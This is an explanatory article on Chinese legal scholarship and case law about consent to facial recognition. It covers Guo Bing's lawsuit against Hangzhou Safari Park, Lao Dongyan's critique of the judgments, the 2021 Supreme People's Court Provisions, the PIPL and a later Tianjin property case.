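# Chinese legal scholarship on facial recognition and consent since Guo Bing v. Hangzhou Safari Park

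## What did Guo Bing ask the courts to decide, and what did they decide?

*Guo Bing v. Hangzhou Safari Park* was the first lawsuit over facial recognition in China. Guo Bing taught law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in Hangzhou and held an annual pass to a wildlife park there. In October 2019 the park told pass holders that they could no longer enter without registering their faces, and Guo sued. Two courts ruled partly in his favour, in November 2020 and April 2021, and a third declined to reopen the case. Little money was at stake, but the case drew national attention because face scanners were spreading through Chinese stations, offices and housing compounds with hardly any law to govern them. Chinese legal scholars have argued ever since over a question the case raised, which is how much a customer's agreement should count when a business demands a face scan.

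### How a face scan works

Facial recognition software finds the face in an ordinary camera image and converts it into a string of numbers, called a template. Templates from two pictures of the same person are similar, while those from different people differ. The operator stores the template with a name or card number. When the person returns, the camera takes a new picture, the software computes a new template, and the gate opens if the two templates are close enough. The operator sets how close they must be, and a stricter setting lets in fewer of the wrong people but turns away more genuine pass holders.

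Identity verification is a one-to-one comparison. For example, a visitor presents a card and the software checks the visitor's face against the single record for that card. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the software searches a set of stored faces for a particular person. A park gate could use either method, but identification is more worrying because it also lets an operator pick out people who have presented nothing and may not know that a camera is on them.

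Both depend on stored facial information. Rules that Chinese regulators issued in 2025 define facial information as biometric information on the facial features of an identified or identifiable person, according to the law firm Hunton's *China releases new rules regarding the use of facial recognition technology* (2025). When Guo sued, it was less clear whether a plain photograph counted. In *第一案之后* ("After the First Case"), Wang Yuwei and Li Sixiao, two lawyers at the Guantao firm, pointed out that "face photograph" is not a legal term and thought it wrong to class every such photograph as biometric information straight away. This mattered for Guo because the park had photographed him and maintained that it never turned the picture into facial recognition data.

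### What the law required in 2019

No Chinese statute dealt with facial recognition at the time. *FRT Regulation in China* (Lee and Zhou, 2025) describes piecemeal rules on personal data, most of them in laws about cybercrime and cybersecurity breaches. Guo could rely on two main statutes.

Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, required network operators to follow the principles of legality, propriety and necessity when collecting and using personal information. They also had to publish their rules, state the purpose, method and scope of collection, and obtain the person's consent. Article 43 gave people the right to have their information deleted if an operator broke the law or its agreement with them. Article 29 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law, as amended in 2013, placed much the same duties on businesses that collect customers' data. Article 26 of that law,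 which became important in this case, also voids any standard term or shop notice that unfairly restricts consumers' rights or adds to their burdens.

Neither statute defined the three principles. Roughly, legality means that the collector complies with the law, propriety concerns the purpose, and necessity concerns the means. Necessity allows a processor, the organisation that decides why and how to handle the data, to go only as far as the purpose requires. A 2017 national standard added that collectors of sensitive information needed the person's explicit agreement, given voluntarily, specifically and with full knowledge. It also limited collection to information directly connected with the service, meaning information the service could not function without. The standard was only a recommendation, but the Tsinghua University law professor Lao Dongyan (2022) treats it as spelling out what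 Article 41 already required, in an analysis of the judgments in Guo's case titled *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*.

### From fingerprints to faces

In April 2019 Guo paid 1,360 yuan, about 200 US dollars, for an annual pass covering himself and his wife. The couple gave the park their names and identity card numbers, had their photographs taken, and registered their fingerprints for entry. The park later decided to replace fingerprint entry with facial recognition. It put up notices at the park, and in July it texted pass holders about activating face entry. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and sent a second message saying that anyone who had not registered their face could not enter in the normal way.

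Guo received that message on 17 October. He first considered a public interest lawsuit, which prosecutors can bring, and forwarded the text to a friend in a prosecutor's office, who replied that prosecutors would need a much firmer legal basis. So Guo went to the park himself. He recalled in Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China* that staff there were scanning visitors' faces with their own phones. *Focus tightens on facial recognition* (Cao, 2021) reports that when he asked who had authorised the system and what devices it used, nobody could give him a clear answer. The park would not cancel his pass and refund him. On 28 October 2019 he sued in the Fuyang District People's Court in Hangzhou.

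The park said it had introduced facial recognition for convenience, because some visitors had complained that the fingerprint gates were slow. About a week after Guo sued, an employee said that visitors could choose between fingerprints and faces, according to China Daily's *Park alters entry rules following facial recognition tech lawsuit* (2019).

Guo asked for a good deal more than his money back, and the two courts dealt with his requests as follows.

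| What Guo asked for | Fuyang District court, 20 November 2020 | Hangzhou Intermediate court, 9 April 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A declaration that the terms requiring fingerprints were void | No | No |
| A declaration that the notices and messages requiring face scans were void | No | No |
| Deletion of his photograph and other facial data | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion of his fingerprints | No | Yes |
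| A third party to witness the deletion | No | No |
| A finding of fraud | No | No |
| Compensation | 1,038 yuan | 1,038 yuan |

Guo based his claims for the declarations on the Consumer Rights Protection Law and the Cybersecurity Law. He argued that the park was both a business dealing with a consumer and a network operator dealing with a user, that its demand for fingerprints and faces was an unlawful term in a standard-form contract, and that it had a duty to keep his data secure as well as to delete it. Article 43 of the Cybersecurity Law was the obvious basis for a right to deletion. His lawyer, Ma Ce, told Wu, a reporter for the state broadcaster CGTN, that the case also drew on contract law, for the compensation, and on national standards for personal information.

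The judges cited the same consumer statute, but they put the General Provisions of the Civil Law and the Contract Law first and did not apply the Cybersecurity Law. This made the case a dispute between two equal parties over whether one had broken a contract, which, as Lao notes, was also how the park had framed its defence.

### The judgment of November 2020

The Fuyang court's adjudication committee, the body of senior judges that takes up difficult cases, discussed the matter, and the court convened a meeting of experts on the right to deletion. The court issued its judgment, numbered (2019) Zhe 0111 Min Chu 6971, on 20 November 2020.

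The judges started from the premise that Chinese law does not forbid businesses to collect consumers' personal information but supervises how they handle it. According to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021), the judges reasoned that a business must satisfy the three principles and obtain consent when it collects data, keep the data safe while it holds them, and bear liability for any harm if they leak.

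Guo lost on fingerprints. The park had told buyers in conspicuous lettering that they would have to provide personal information, including fingerprints, and the court considered this a reasonable warning. It found that Guo had consented because he then bought the pass voluntarily, gave his prints and used them to enter several times. The court also found that the purpose satisfied the three principles, because biometric checks tell pass holders apart from other people and speed up the queue. In its view, the park had not taken away his freedom to choose as a consumer, since anyone who disliked the terms could buy a single-entry ticket. That ticket cost 220 yuan a visit, compared with 1,360 yuan for a year of unlimited visits for two.

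The switch to face scans, however, breached the contract. Guo's April contract was for entry by fingerprint, and the park changed that term unilaterally while the contract was still running. Guo had clearly refused the change and, as the party who had kept to the contract, could hold the park liable.

Guo's refusal also defeated his request for a declaration. According to China Justice Observer's *China's First Case Over Facial Recognition Ruled in Hangzhou* (2020), the court reasoned that because he had not accepted the new terms, the notices and messages had never become part of his contract and had no legal effect on him. It concluded that he therefore had no direct legal interest in whether they were valid, and declined to declare them void. The reasoning is coherent as contract law, but it prevents customers who refuse a term from getting a ruling on it. Those who give in may be treated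 as having consented, as the court's handling of the fingerprints suggests.

Guo's only success on data protection at this stage concerned the photographs. The parties had agreed on entry by fingerprint alone, so the court held that photographing him and his wife went beyond what was necessary. It ordered the park to delete the facial data he had supplied with his application, including photographs.

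The award came to 1,038 yuan, with 678 yuan for the lost benefit of the contract and 360 yuan for travel. The 678 yuan seems to be a payment for unused time on the annual pass, which cost 1,360 yuan, because 182 of 365 days at that price comes to 678 yuan.

### The appeal and the refused retrial

Both sides appealed. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held a public hearing on 29 December 2020 (Ma Zhenhuan, 2021, *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case*) and gave judgment on 9 April 2021 in case (2020) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10940. It upheld the award and the order on facial data, and added an order to delete the fingerprints.

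The appeal judges said more than the Fuyang court about why biometric data are special. They said courts should treat such data with particular caution because they reveal a person's physical and behavioural characteristics, and a leak or misuse can lead to discrimination or endanger the person's safety and property. They also gave a different reason for deleting the photograph. The park said that it had never processed the picture into facial recognition data, but the court answered that the park had meant to do so, which went beyond the purpose for which it took the picture and was therefore improper. The messages telling Guo to activate face entry showed a possible danger to his personality interests, the interests in dignity and identity that Chinese civil law protects. The judges did not find that the park had committed a tort, a civil wrong independent of the contract.

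The reasoning on the fingerprints was shorter. Guo's consent in April 2019 had been valid, but the park had since stopped using fingerprint entry and had no reason to keep the prints, though the employee who offered visitors a choice in November 2019 had implied otherwise. This part of the judgment is probably the most useful for later cases, because it means that consent does not entitle a business to keep data it no longer needs for its original purpose.

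The appeal court otherwise agreed with the lower court. It accepted biometric checks as a proper way to control a pass that belongs to one named person, because they are accurate and convenient. Both courts also required Guo to prove that the park had stored or used his data carelessly, and when he could not, they presumed that it had not.

Guo thought the court was wrong to deny that he and the park had agreed on entry by face scan. He told Sixth Tone that both sides accepted that they had. This mattered to him because, if there was an agreement, the court would have had to examine whether the park's use of the technology was legitimate and necessary, rather than deciding the case on breach of contract alone. On the day of the judgment he had also told Wu that the park obtained his facial data "through deceptive means". The two statements are consistent only if he meant that the park had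 misled him into agreeing.

Chinese civil cases normally end after a trial and one appeal, though a party can ask a higher court to reopen a case. Guo applied to the Zhejiang High People's Court in early May 2021, and it rejected his application in ruling (2021) Zhe Min Shen 2672.

### The question the courts left open

No court decided whether the park could refuse entry to other visitors who would not let it scan their faces. Days after the first judgment, Xinmin Evening News' *看动物刷人脸* (2020) observed that the ruling settled one man's problem but did not decide whether scanning visitors' faces was lawful in itself. Xinmei Shen, in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*, made the same point about the appeal. Lao is more critical. In her view, the courts accepted that the notices were effective for other pass holders, and helped the park keep using biometric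 entry by approving it in general terms as proper and necessary.

Guo had sued to get this question answered. He said at the outset that he wanted "to fight the abuse of facial recognition" and was not seeking compensation. He was challenging what Chinese consumers call an overlord clause, a term that a business imposes because its customers have no power to refuse, and he hoped that a ruling against this one would deter other venues. He told Sixth Tone that an order merely to delete his own data was "basically a waste of paper" if the park carried on as before. Official opinion of the case was much more favorable. China Central Television, working with the Supreme People's Court, named it one of the ten most important cases of 2021, Lee and Zhou report, and judicial publications held it up as a model of personal information protection.

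The park had not settled on a policy. When a Sixth Tone reporter posing as a customer asked about an annual pass in April 2021, an employee first said the face scan was compulsory. The reporter asked whether it was possible to register without one, and the employee said "OK".

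## What did legal scholars criticise in the judgments?

The fullest critique of the judgments is Lao Dongyan's early 2022 article in the Chinese journal *Global Law Review*. Lao specialises in criminal law and had already criticised facial recognition publicly. In October 2019, the month Guo sued, she wrote a widely shared essay against plans to scan faces at security checks in the Beijing subway, according to China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan*. The next year she led a group of homeowners opposing compulsory face scans at the entrance to their housing compound.

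Lao credits the courts with recognising the right to deletion and preparing the case with unusual care. But she thinks they avoided the hard question, which the law had not settled, of who should enjoy the benefits of a new technology and who should bear its risks. She makes six objections, three about the rights of people who hand over data and three about the processor's duties.

### Breach of contract or violation of a right

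Chinese civil lawyers distinguish rights from interests, which the law generally protects less strongly. Lao argues that existing statutes, read together, already made Guo's biometric data a right, and objects that the judges treated it as an interest. Article 14 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law gives consumers a right to have their personal information protected. The Criminal Law places the offence of infringing citizens' personal information in its chapter on personal and democratic rights. The Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, does not call personal information a right but covers it in the same chapter as the right to privacy. Lao argues that if Guo had a right, extracting his facial data without consent was a tort as well as a breach of contract.

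That conclusion depends on the park having extracted facial recognition data from Guo's photograph, which the appeal court did not find. The park said it had never done so, and the judges held only that it had intended to. Lao writes as if the extraction had taken place. If the park merely kept a photograph, a tort is harder to establish, especially as the lawyers Wang and Li had argued that a face photograph does not automatically count as biometric information.

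Other scholars disagreed about the legal premise too. In the same issue of the journal, Mei Xiaying (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* ("Social Risk Control or the Protection of Individual Interests"), reads the Civil Code as treating personal information as a personality interest, which is closer to the courts' position. Mei also warns that a focus on individual entitlements can crowd out data protection's public purpose of controlling risks to society. Zhang Xiang (2022), in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* ("A Constitutional Justification of the Right to Personal Information"), goes further than Lao and argues for a constitutional right. But Zhang doubts that this right should consist in control over one's data, and cites the decline of notice and consent as a sign of that idea's limits.

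Lao objects to the courts deciding the case on breach of contract, because a park that writes the terms and runs the gates is in a much stronger position than a visitor, and she expects rules made for equals to favour the stronger side. Guo had brought a contract claim, and it was the simplest ground on which to decide in his favour, but the judges had other options. He had also relied on the Cybersecurity Law and, Xinmin Evening News reported, sued for invasion of privacy.

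### Whether agreeing amounts to consent

Lao's objection on consent matters most for later cases. She criticises the courts for treating consent as a plain question of fact, settled by Guo's giving his fingerprints and using them at the gate. In her view, this cooperation could legally count as consent only if the park had first given him enough information and he had a reasonable alternative.

On the first condition, Lao relies on Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law and the 2017 national standard. The standard required collectors to tell people which types of information each function of their service needed. Collectors also had to explain the purpose and method of collection, how often they would collect data, where and how long they would store it, how well they could protect it, and whether they would share or publish it. The park's notices covered much less and did not mention any risk.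 Lao concludes that neither the pass holders who gave fingerprints nor those who later activated face entry had validly consented.

On the second condition, the courts answered that anyone who disliked the terms could buy a single-entry ticket. Lao replies that a ticket at 220 yuan is not comparable to a year of unlimited visits at 1,380 yuan. (Her summary of the facts gives the price of the pass as 1,360 yuan, but the difference does not affect her argument.) The gap is wider than she describes, because the pass covered two people. If a single ticket admitted one person, a couple would have paid 1,320 yuan for three visits and 1,760 yuan for four, so the pass would have been cheaper from the fourth visit on.

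Lao rejects the argument that the discount was the park's payment for the data and that Guo was free to refuse the bargain. She argues that the pass is cheap per visit because it is for regular visitors, and that the park checks identity only because the pass belongs to a named person. The park should therefore, in principle, accept any reliable proof of identity, and consumers need to be able to choose how they prove who they are while holding the same pass. In her view, the park restricted consumers' rights and added to their burdens by tying the pass to biometric entry, which is close to the wording of the consumer statute on void terms.

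This argument is persuasive, but it depends on what one takes the product to be. Nobody needs an annual pass to a wildlife park, and a judge who sees the product as a day out will find that visitors had a choice. The courts' view is harder to defend when someone already holds a pass and learns halfway through the year that the gate now requires facial recognition. The courts did protect Guo in that situation, accepting that he had refused it and holding that the notices had never become terms of his contract.

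The judgments protected Guo because he had refused to register his face, though the reporting leaves some doubt about whether he did refuse. The courts found that he had not agreed, but China Daily wrote in 2021 that he had complied with the demand, and quoted him as saying "I was forced to do this". Most pass holders who wanted to keep visiting presumably did register, and so could not count on the same protection.

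Like Lao, Zhao (2020) asked judges to read consent more strictly. *Ownership and Protection of Face Recognition Information from the Perspective of Civil Code* appeared in Beihang University's social sciences journal while the case was still before the courts. Zhao welcomed the Civil Code as the first to respond to public concern about personal information, but thought it did not meet the special needs of facial information, which people cannot change and which is part of their personality. Zhao therefore wanted judges to reinterpret informed consent within the existing Code, and lawmakers to write special rules for biometric data in administrative regulations and ministry rules. Lao expects a good deal from judges, whereas Zhao thought that interpretation alone would not be enough.

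### Necessity apart from consent

Lao treats necessity as a separate requirement, so even perfect consent would not have been enough for her. She first notes that Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 1035 of the Civil Code both list legality, propriety and necessity alongside consent, which would be redundant if consent were enough to satisfy these principles. The PIPL, China's later general statute on personal information, puts the three principles in Article 5, among its general provisions, and Lao reads consent as one of the more specific rules under them.

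She then applies the principle to the park, using the national standard's test of whether the service could function without the information. The annual pass gives its holder unlimited entry for a year, which staff could provide by checking identity cards by hand. The park already had Guo's name and card number. The courts had relied on shorter queues and greater accuracy, but Lao considers these gains slight and far out of proportion to the risk that facial data will be leaked or misused. She adds that almost any use of facial recognition would pass the test if saving time were enough.

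Lao makes two arguments, and the one about proportion is better. Almost no convenience is strictly necessary to a service, so a rule that forbids every use of data a business could do without would also forbid many harmless ones. Weighing the benefit against the risk avoids this problem, but it requires evidence that neither the courts nor Lao supplied, such as how long the queues were and how much staff would have cost.

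Du Guodong and Liu Qiang viewed the judgments much more favourably in their commentary for China Justice Observer. They drew nearly the opposite lesson from Lao, concluding that Chinese courts will examine propriety and necessity even when a person has agreed to the collection. They point out that the appeal court ordered the park to delete Guo's fingerprints although he had validly consented to giving them. The first court had also held that collecting his facial data went beyond what was necessary.

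The fingerprint order counts against Lao's objection, since necessity there overrode an earlier consent. The ruling on facial data is weaker evidence against her. The first court called the photograph unnecessary because the parties had agreed on entry by fingerprint, so it judged necessity by the contract. The judges did not ask in either ruling whether the park could have run its gates without biometrics. Lao's objection therefore holds for the collection of data, but she overstates it when she writes that the principle would lose all force.

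### Deletion, security and the special risks of faces

Lao also objects to both courts' refusal of Guo's request for a third party to witness the deletion of his data. She argues that a right to deletion means little if the processor alone decides whether and how to carry it out, and calls a witness a necessary safeguard. She cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Civil Code and successive drafts of the PIPL to show that lawmakers were steadily strengthening the right. However, none of the provisions she cites requires a witness, so the judges would have had to devise that remedy themselves. A witness could confirm that staff had erased a particular record but could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

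Lao gives the appeal court too little credit on deletion when she concludes that the judges did almost nothing to develop the law. They ordered the park to erase fingerprints it no longer used, whereas Article 43 of the Cybersecurity Law provided for deletion where an operator had broken the law or an agreement. By Lao's own account, the final PIPL allows deletion when data are no longer necessary for their purpose, so the court had reached a similar result months before the statute passed.

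On security, she objects that the courts made Guo prove that the park had handled his data carelessly and, when he could not, presumed that it had been careful. She reads the Cybersecurity Law, the national standard and the draft PIPL as requiring the processor to protect data and assess the risks in advance, and infers that the processor should have to prove that it did so. This does not follow automatically, because a duty to take care does not settle who must prove a failure, and claimants ordinarily prove their own case. Her conclusion makes practical sense, though, because a visitor can notice staff scanning faces with their phones, as Guo did, but cannot inspect the park's servers or its contracts with suppliers.

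Finally, Lao objects that the judges treated faces much like any other data. She lists the dangers of facial recognition as exposure of a person's whole life, leaks, manipulation, discrimination, difficulty obtaining a remedy, and a society under constant watch. The appeal court acknowledged some of these and called for stricter protection. Lao argues that the result did not provide it, because the judges set a low bar for consent, necessity and what counts as a choice, and did nothing to ensure that deletion took place. This objection largely repeats her others, but it identifies a real gap between what the court said about biometric data and the tests it applied.

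### How far the judges could have gone

Much of what Lao wanted later became law, but the courts can fairly answer that it was not law when they ruled. The PIPL passed on 20 August 2021 and took effect on 1 November, well after both judgments. Lao knows this, but replies that the first draft was published in October 2020, a month before the first ruling, and that anyone could see which way the law was moving. She sees hard cases as an opportunity for the law to adapt, and adds that Chinese judges have often used general principles to protect things no statute mentioned, including domain names and databases that lacked originality.

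Lao draws on a draft bill, which is a weak basis for deciding what a park owed its customers in 2019, but she needs it less than she suggests. Her objections on consent and necessity rest mainly on Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law, which had been in force since 2017 and which the judges could have applied without making new law. Only her demand for a witness to the deletion would have required them to make new law.

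Lao also criticises the courts for weighing only Guo's interest against the park's. She thinks they should have included the public's interest in how the technology spreads. She suggests that judges should imagine how others would behave once they heard the result. Guo litigated for about a year and a half and received 1,038 yuan, so a customer would learn that it is wiser to give in. A business would learn that few people sue, and that even if it loses it need only delete the data and pay a small sum.

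State media drew a different message from the case, telling people they could now "bravely say no to facial recognition", Shen reported. In March 2021, prosecutors in the southern city of Jiangmen also began public interest litigation against housing compounds that had collected residents' facial data. Guo, however, credited such action to the Civil Code and a television exposé rather than to his own lawsuit. Lao's prediction is plausible given the incentives, but she offers no evidence of what businesses did after the judgments.

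Like Lao, Guo wanted the judges to go further. But Lao criticises them for finding consent too easily, whereas Guo criticised them for denying that he had agreed to the face scan. The two criticisms are compatible, because a person can in fact agree to something without giving legally valid consent. Guo suspected that the judges avoided ruling on the face scan itself because a ruling would have affected many other businesses. Lao regrets their caution but finds it understandable given the public pressure and the position of Chinese courts.

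### Technological neutrality and the case for a threshold

The last part of Lao's article moves beyond the judgments to reject an argument often used to defend facial recognition, that technology is neutral and, like a kitchen knife, does good or harm depending on who holds it. Lao argues that developers build a technology for a purpose and make choices that reflect their own values and interests. Companies profit from facial recognition and governments gain control and efficiency, while the people whose faces are scanned had no part in designing it. She also considers the idea of neutrality dangerous in practice because it keeps attention away from the development stage, and by the time a technology is widespread, the best moment to regulate it has usually passed.

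According to her, the law already treats technologies differently depending on the kind and size of the risk and whether the harm is reversible.

| Legal attitude | When it applies | Lao's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ban | Risks are incalculable and hard to reverse, and moral condemnation is nearly unanimous | Implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos |
| Ban with exceptions | Benefits may be large, but the risks are hard to predict and threaten values such as freedom | Facial recognition |
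| Permission under rules | Benefits outweigh risks that are fairly controllable | Self-driving vehicles |

The first court started from the view that Chinese law does not forbid businesses to collect personal information. Banning facial recognition with exceptions would reverse that starting point, and the park would have had to show that an exception applied before the question of consent arose. Lao's model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which prohibits the processing of biometric data in principle but whose exceptions include the person's explicit consent. A ban of this kind can therefore lead back to the dispute over what counts as consent, unless lawmakers also limit the purposes for which people may give it.

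Her classification is also rather coarse. Unlocking one's own phone and searching a crowd for a particular person can both use facial recognition, but they differ greatly in the risks she cares about. By her own criteria, some identity verification might belong with the technologies the law permits subject to rules.

Guo took a similar position in his proposals for legislation. During the public consultation on the draft PIPL, he submitted a *Proposal on Improving the Special Protection of Biometric Information*, which China Justice Observer describes as a call to raise the threshold for using facial recognition. He told China Daily in 2021 that not everyone should be able to use the technology, and that a third party should assess whether those who collect facial data can protect it. He also welcomed a clause in the draft that required the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet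 regulator, to write special rules for facial recognition. With a higher threshold, customers would not have to sue, which Guo thought too difficult for most people. But assessing security would not settle Lao's question about necessity, since a wildlife park could protect its visitors' facial data and still have no good reason to collect it.

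## When does consent to a face scan count under the 2021 rules?

On 28 July 2021, less than four months after the appeal judgment in Guo's case, the Supreme People's Court issued sixteen articles on how Chinese judges should decide civil disputes about facial recognition. These 2021 Provisions, which took effect on 1 August, describe situations in which a business cannot rely on a person's agreement to a face scan. The statutes applied in Guo's case had left this largely to the judge.

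### Why the court acted before the legislature

The 2021 Provisions are a judicial interpretation, a set of general rules in which the Supreme People's Court instructs lower courts on how to apply existing statutes. The court can issue one without a particular case before it. According to Dentons' *China's Highest Court Clarifies Judicial Rules In Civil Disputes* (2021), such a document is not legislation and cannot go beyond the statutes it interprets. The Chinese preamble, reproduced in Mok's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of the Law* (2021), lists five of these statutes: the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Consumer Rights Protection Law, the E-Commerce Law and the Civil Procedure Law. The PIPL is missing because the legislature had not yet passed it. The court knew the PIPL was coming and, according to Dentons, meant the Provisions to fit with it.

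Facial recognition was spreading too fast for the court to delay issuing rules. In *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (China Justice Observer, 2021), Du Guodong describes shops that analysed customers' age, gender and mood without consent, and people who openly sold facial data. A People's Daily commentary, *对滥用人脸识别说“不”* ("Saying No to the Abuse of Facial Recognition"), presented the judgment in Guo's case and the new rules as parts of one judicial effort to curb abuse. But the preamble also lists the healthy development of the digital economy as an aim, and the court left businesses considerable freedom to use the technology.

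China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues New Rules for Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) explains that Article 1 limits the Provisions to disputes between parties of equal legal status. They therefore do not govern the police. They cover facial information processed with facial recognition technology or generated by using it, so a business could still argue, as the wildlife park did, that it had only kept a photograph.

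### When agreement is no defence

Article 2 lists acts that infringe a person's personality rights and interests, including the use of facial recognition in hotels, shops, banks, stations, stadiums and similar places in breach of laws or administrative regulations. Processors also infringe these rights if they do not disclose their processing rules and purposes, go beyond what they stated or agreed, fail to secure the data, or pass it on unlawfully. A final clause covers any other breach of the principles of legality, propriety and necessity. The article largely answers Lao's objection that the courts had treated Guo's dispute as a matter of contract, since someone in his position can now choose to sue either in tort or for breach of contract.

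When the processing is based on consent, Article 2 requires separate consent, meaning agreement given specifically to the face scan. Accepting a page of general terms is not enough. For a child, the guardian must consent.

Under Article 4, a processor cannot defend itself by pointing to a person's consent in these situations:

- The processor would provide a product or service only to people who agreed to the processing of their facial information, although the service did not need it.
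- The processor bundled the request with other permissions.
- The processor forced the person to agree in some other way, openly or in disguise.

Had these rules applied in 2019, they would have helped pass holders who registered their faces to avoid being turned away. The park would have had to argue that an annual pass could not work without face scans, although it had previously used fingerprints for the same pass. Its argument that visitors could buy single-entry tickets would also have been weaker, because Article 4 depends on whether the scan is necessary for the service in question. On this point the Supreme People's Court came close to Lao's position.

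The difficulty is that Article 4 does not define "necessary". Speed and accuracy had been enough for the judges in Guo's case. A judge who describes the service as fast entry for named pass holders could still conclude that it needs a face scan. The South China Morning Post's *You have a choice* presented the rules as empowering people to reject unauthorised collection by hotels, banks and nightclubs, but how much choice they have depends on how the judge describes the service.

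Under the Provisions, valid consent exempts a processor from liability only for *reasonable* processing within the scope of the person's agreement, so a judge can object to excessive processing even if the person accepted it. Garrigues' *China's Supreme People's Court sets rules for facial recognition technology* adds that judges deciding on liability must consider whether the person was a minor, whether there was informed consent, and how necessary the processing was.

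The rule on standard terms is narrower. It lets a person ask a court to declare void a standard-form clause that gives a processor an indefinite, irrevocable and freely transferable right to use facial information. This would not have given Guo the declaration he wanted, because the park's notices demanded only a scan for entry and, in the courts' view, did not bind him anyway. However, the Provisions let a person demand deletion when a processor breaks an agreement about facial information, even if the contract does not mention deletion.

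### Separate consent and necessity under the PIPL

The PIPL, in force since November 2021, made much of this statutory law and extended it to other biometric data, including fingerprints, which the 2021 Provisions do not cover. Article 28 classes biometric information as sensitive because a leak or unlawful use can easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. A processor may handle such information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient necessity and under strict protection. Article 29 also requires the person's separate consent.

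The civil law scholar Wang Liming (2022), in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* ("Basic Issues in the Protection of Sensitive Personal Information"), summarises the rule as "specific purpose plus separate consent" and treats both as conditions for any processing of sensitive information. Garrigues takes separate consent to be required only where consent is the basis for the processing. The wording of Article 13 supports Garrigues, since it lists six grounds other than consent, including necessity for a contract with the person or for a legal duty, and does not require consent from a person whose information is processed on one of them. If Garrigues is right, the necessity requirement in Article 28 matters more than the consent requirement in Article 29, because a processor must meet it whatever ground it relies on.

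The PIPL is also stricter about what a person must know before agreeing. Article 30 requires the processor to explain why it needs the sensitive information and how the processing will affect the person. In China Justice Observer's *Case Study* (2021), Du applies this rule to property developers whom regulators had punished for scanning the faces of prospective buyers. He argues that an honest developer would have to tell visitors that it wanted to identify keen buyers and charge them more, and that no sensible person would agree. The argument is appealing, but it assumes that developers would write honest notices and that visitors would read them.

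Under Articles 15 and 16, a person may withdraw consent, and the processor may not refuse service for that reason unless it needs the information to provide the service. The processor must then delete the data under Article 47. Guo had given his fingerprints willingly, so to have them deleted he had to rely on the appeal judges' view that the park no longer needed them.

### Cameras in public places and other exceptions

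The law does not always require consent. The 2021 Provisions exempt processors from civil liability when they need facial information to respond to a public health emergency, or to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency. They also exempt reasonable use in news reporting for the public interest, and facial recognition in public places that follows state rules and serves public security.

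Article 26 of the PIPL allows equipment that captures images or identifies people in public places only if it is needed for public security, complies with state rules and is marked by a conspicuous sign. Whoever installs it may use the images and identification data only for public security, unless the person gives separate consent to another use.

Read literally, Article 26's exception for consent covers only how an operator uses the data, not whether it may install the equipment. A shop could not then install an identification camera for marketing, even if every customer agreed, because public security does not require the camera. Face gates that serve only to shorten a queue could also be unlawful, if a court regarded a park entrance as a public place. This reading would restrict businesses more than any of the consent rules do. A court might well hesitate to go that far, since it would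 rule out even a gate that visitors freely chose to use.

### Who has to prove what

The courts had left it to Guo to prove carelessness. Under the 2021 Provisions, a processor that claims to have acted lawfully must prove the facts behind that claim, including valid consent and compliance with the three principles. It must also prove any exemption it relies on.

Dentons doubts that this eases claimants' burden of proof much, because a judicial interpretation cannot change the statutory rules on liability. Some judges had already eased that burden in individual cases. In 2015, a man who had received a scam message about his flight sued an online travel agency and an airline, and the court accepted it as enough that he showed the leak very probably came from them. He could not have gathered evidence of how the two companies handled data internally.

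Article 69 of the PIPL goes further by making a processor liable for damage caused by infringing a person's rights in their information, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Lao had wanted processors to bear this burden of proof. The claimant must still prove the infringement and the damage, and damage is hard to prove when a company has scanned a face but has not visibly misused the data.

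### A face-only gate in Tianjin

*Gu Cheng v. Lanzhou Chengguan Property* shows how the rules apply to someone who agreed to a scan and later objected. Gu lived in a Tianjin apartment complex where the local branch of a Lanzhou property company ran the entrance. The branch had introduced facial recognition in February 2020. It took Gu's facial data, apparently when he moved in, and kept them in a database that it said had no network connection. Gu did not dispute this account. He agreed to the scan at first but then complained repeatedly that it was the only way to get in.

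In 2021 he sued the company and its branch, asking them to delete his facial data and confirm the deletion in writing, give him another convenient way to enter, and pay 6,600 yuan for his lawyer. The Heping District court dismissed all his claims. It treated the case as a privacy dispute and counted his lack of evidence of a leak, tampering or loss against him. It also accepted that a building with so many residents needed face scans for epidemic control.

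Gu answered on appeal that he had no reason to prove a leak because he had never alleged one. The Tianjin First Intermediate People's Court decided the appeal on 18 May 2022 ((2022) Jin 01 Min Zhong No. 349). It reclassified the dispute as one about personal information and ruled for him without requiring proof of a leak. The judges rejected the branch's claim that epidemic regulations required face scans, since the branch had produced no evidence for it, but they did not set out a general rule on the burden of proof.

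The judges in Gu's case saw nothing unlawful in the system itself. They reasoned that the branch had introduced it with the consent of owners and occupants, and that it made a crowded complex safer and quicker to enter and had helped during the pandemic. The judges in Guo's case defended biometric gates in much the same way. Gu won because of Article 10 of the 2021 Provisions, which requires a property manager that uses facial recognition as the only way in to offer a reasonable alternative to any owner or occupant who objects and asks for one. The branch argued that the owners' committee had approved the system. The court did not accept this as a reason for refusing Gu, so a majority of neighbours cannot consent on behalf of a resident who objects.

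The court gave the branch five days to delete Gu's facial data and provide another way in. It also awarded him 6,200 yuan, the amount he had paid his lawyer, and made the branch pay 75 yuan in court fees. It declined to hold the parent company jointly liable. The judges did not explain why the order left out the written confirmation of deletion. Without it, Gu, like Guo, had to trust the processor to delete the data.

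The judges awarded lawyer's fees under Article 8 of the Provisions, which treats the reasonable cost of stopping an infringement as part of the claimant's loss. They did not say which of the acts in Article 2 the branch had committed. Presumably the infringement was the branch's refusal to offer an alternative, but a clearer answer would have helped people outside housing compounds, who cannot use Article 10.

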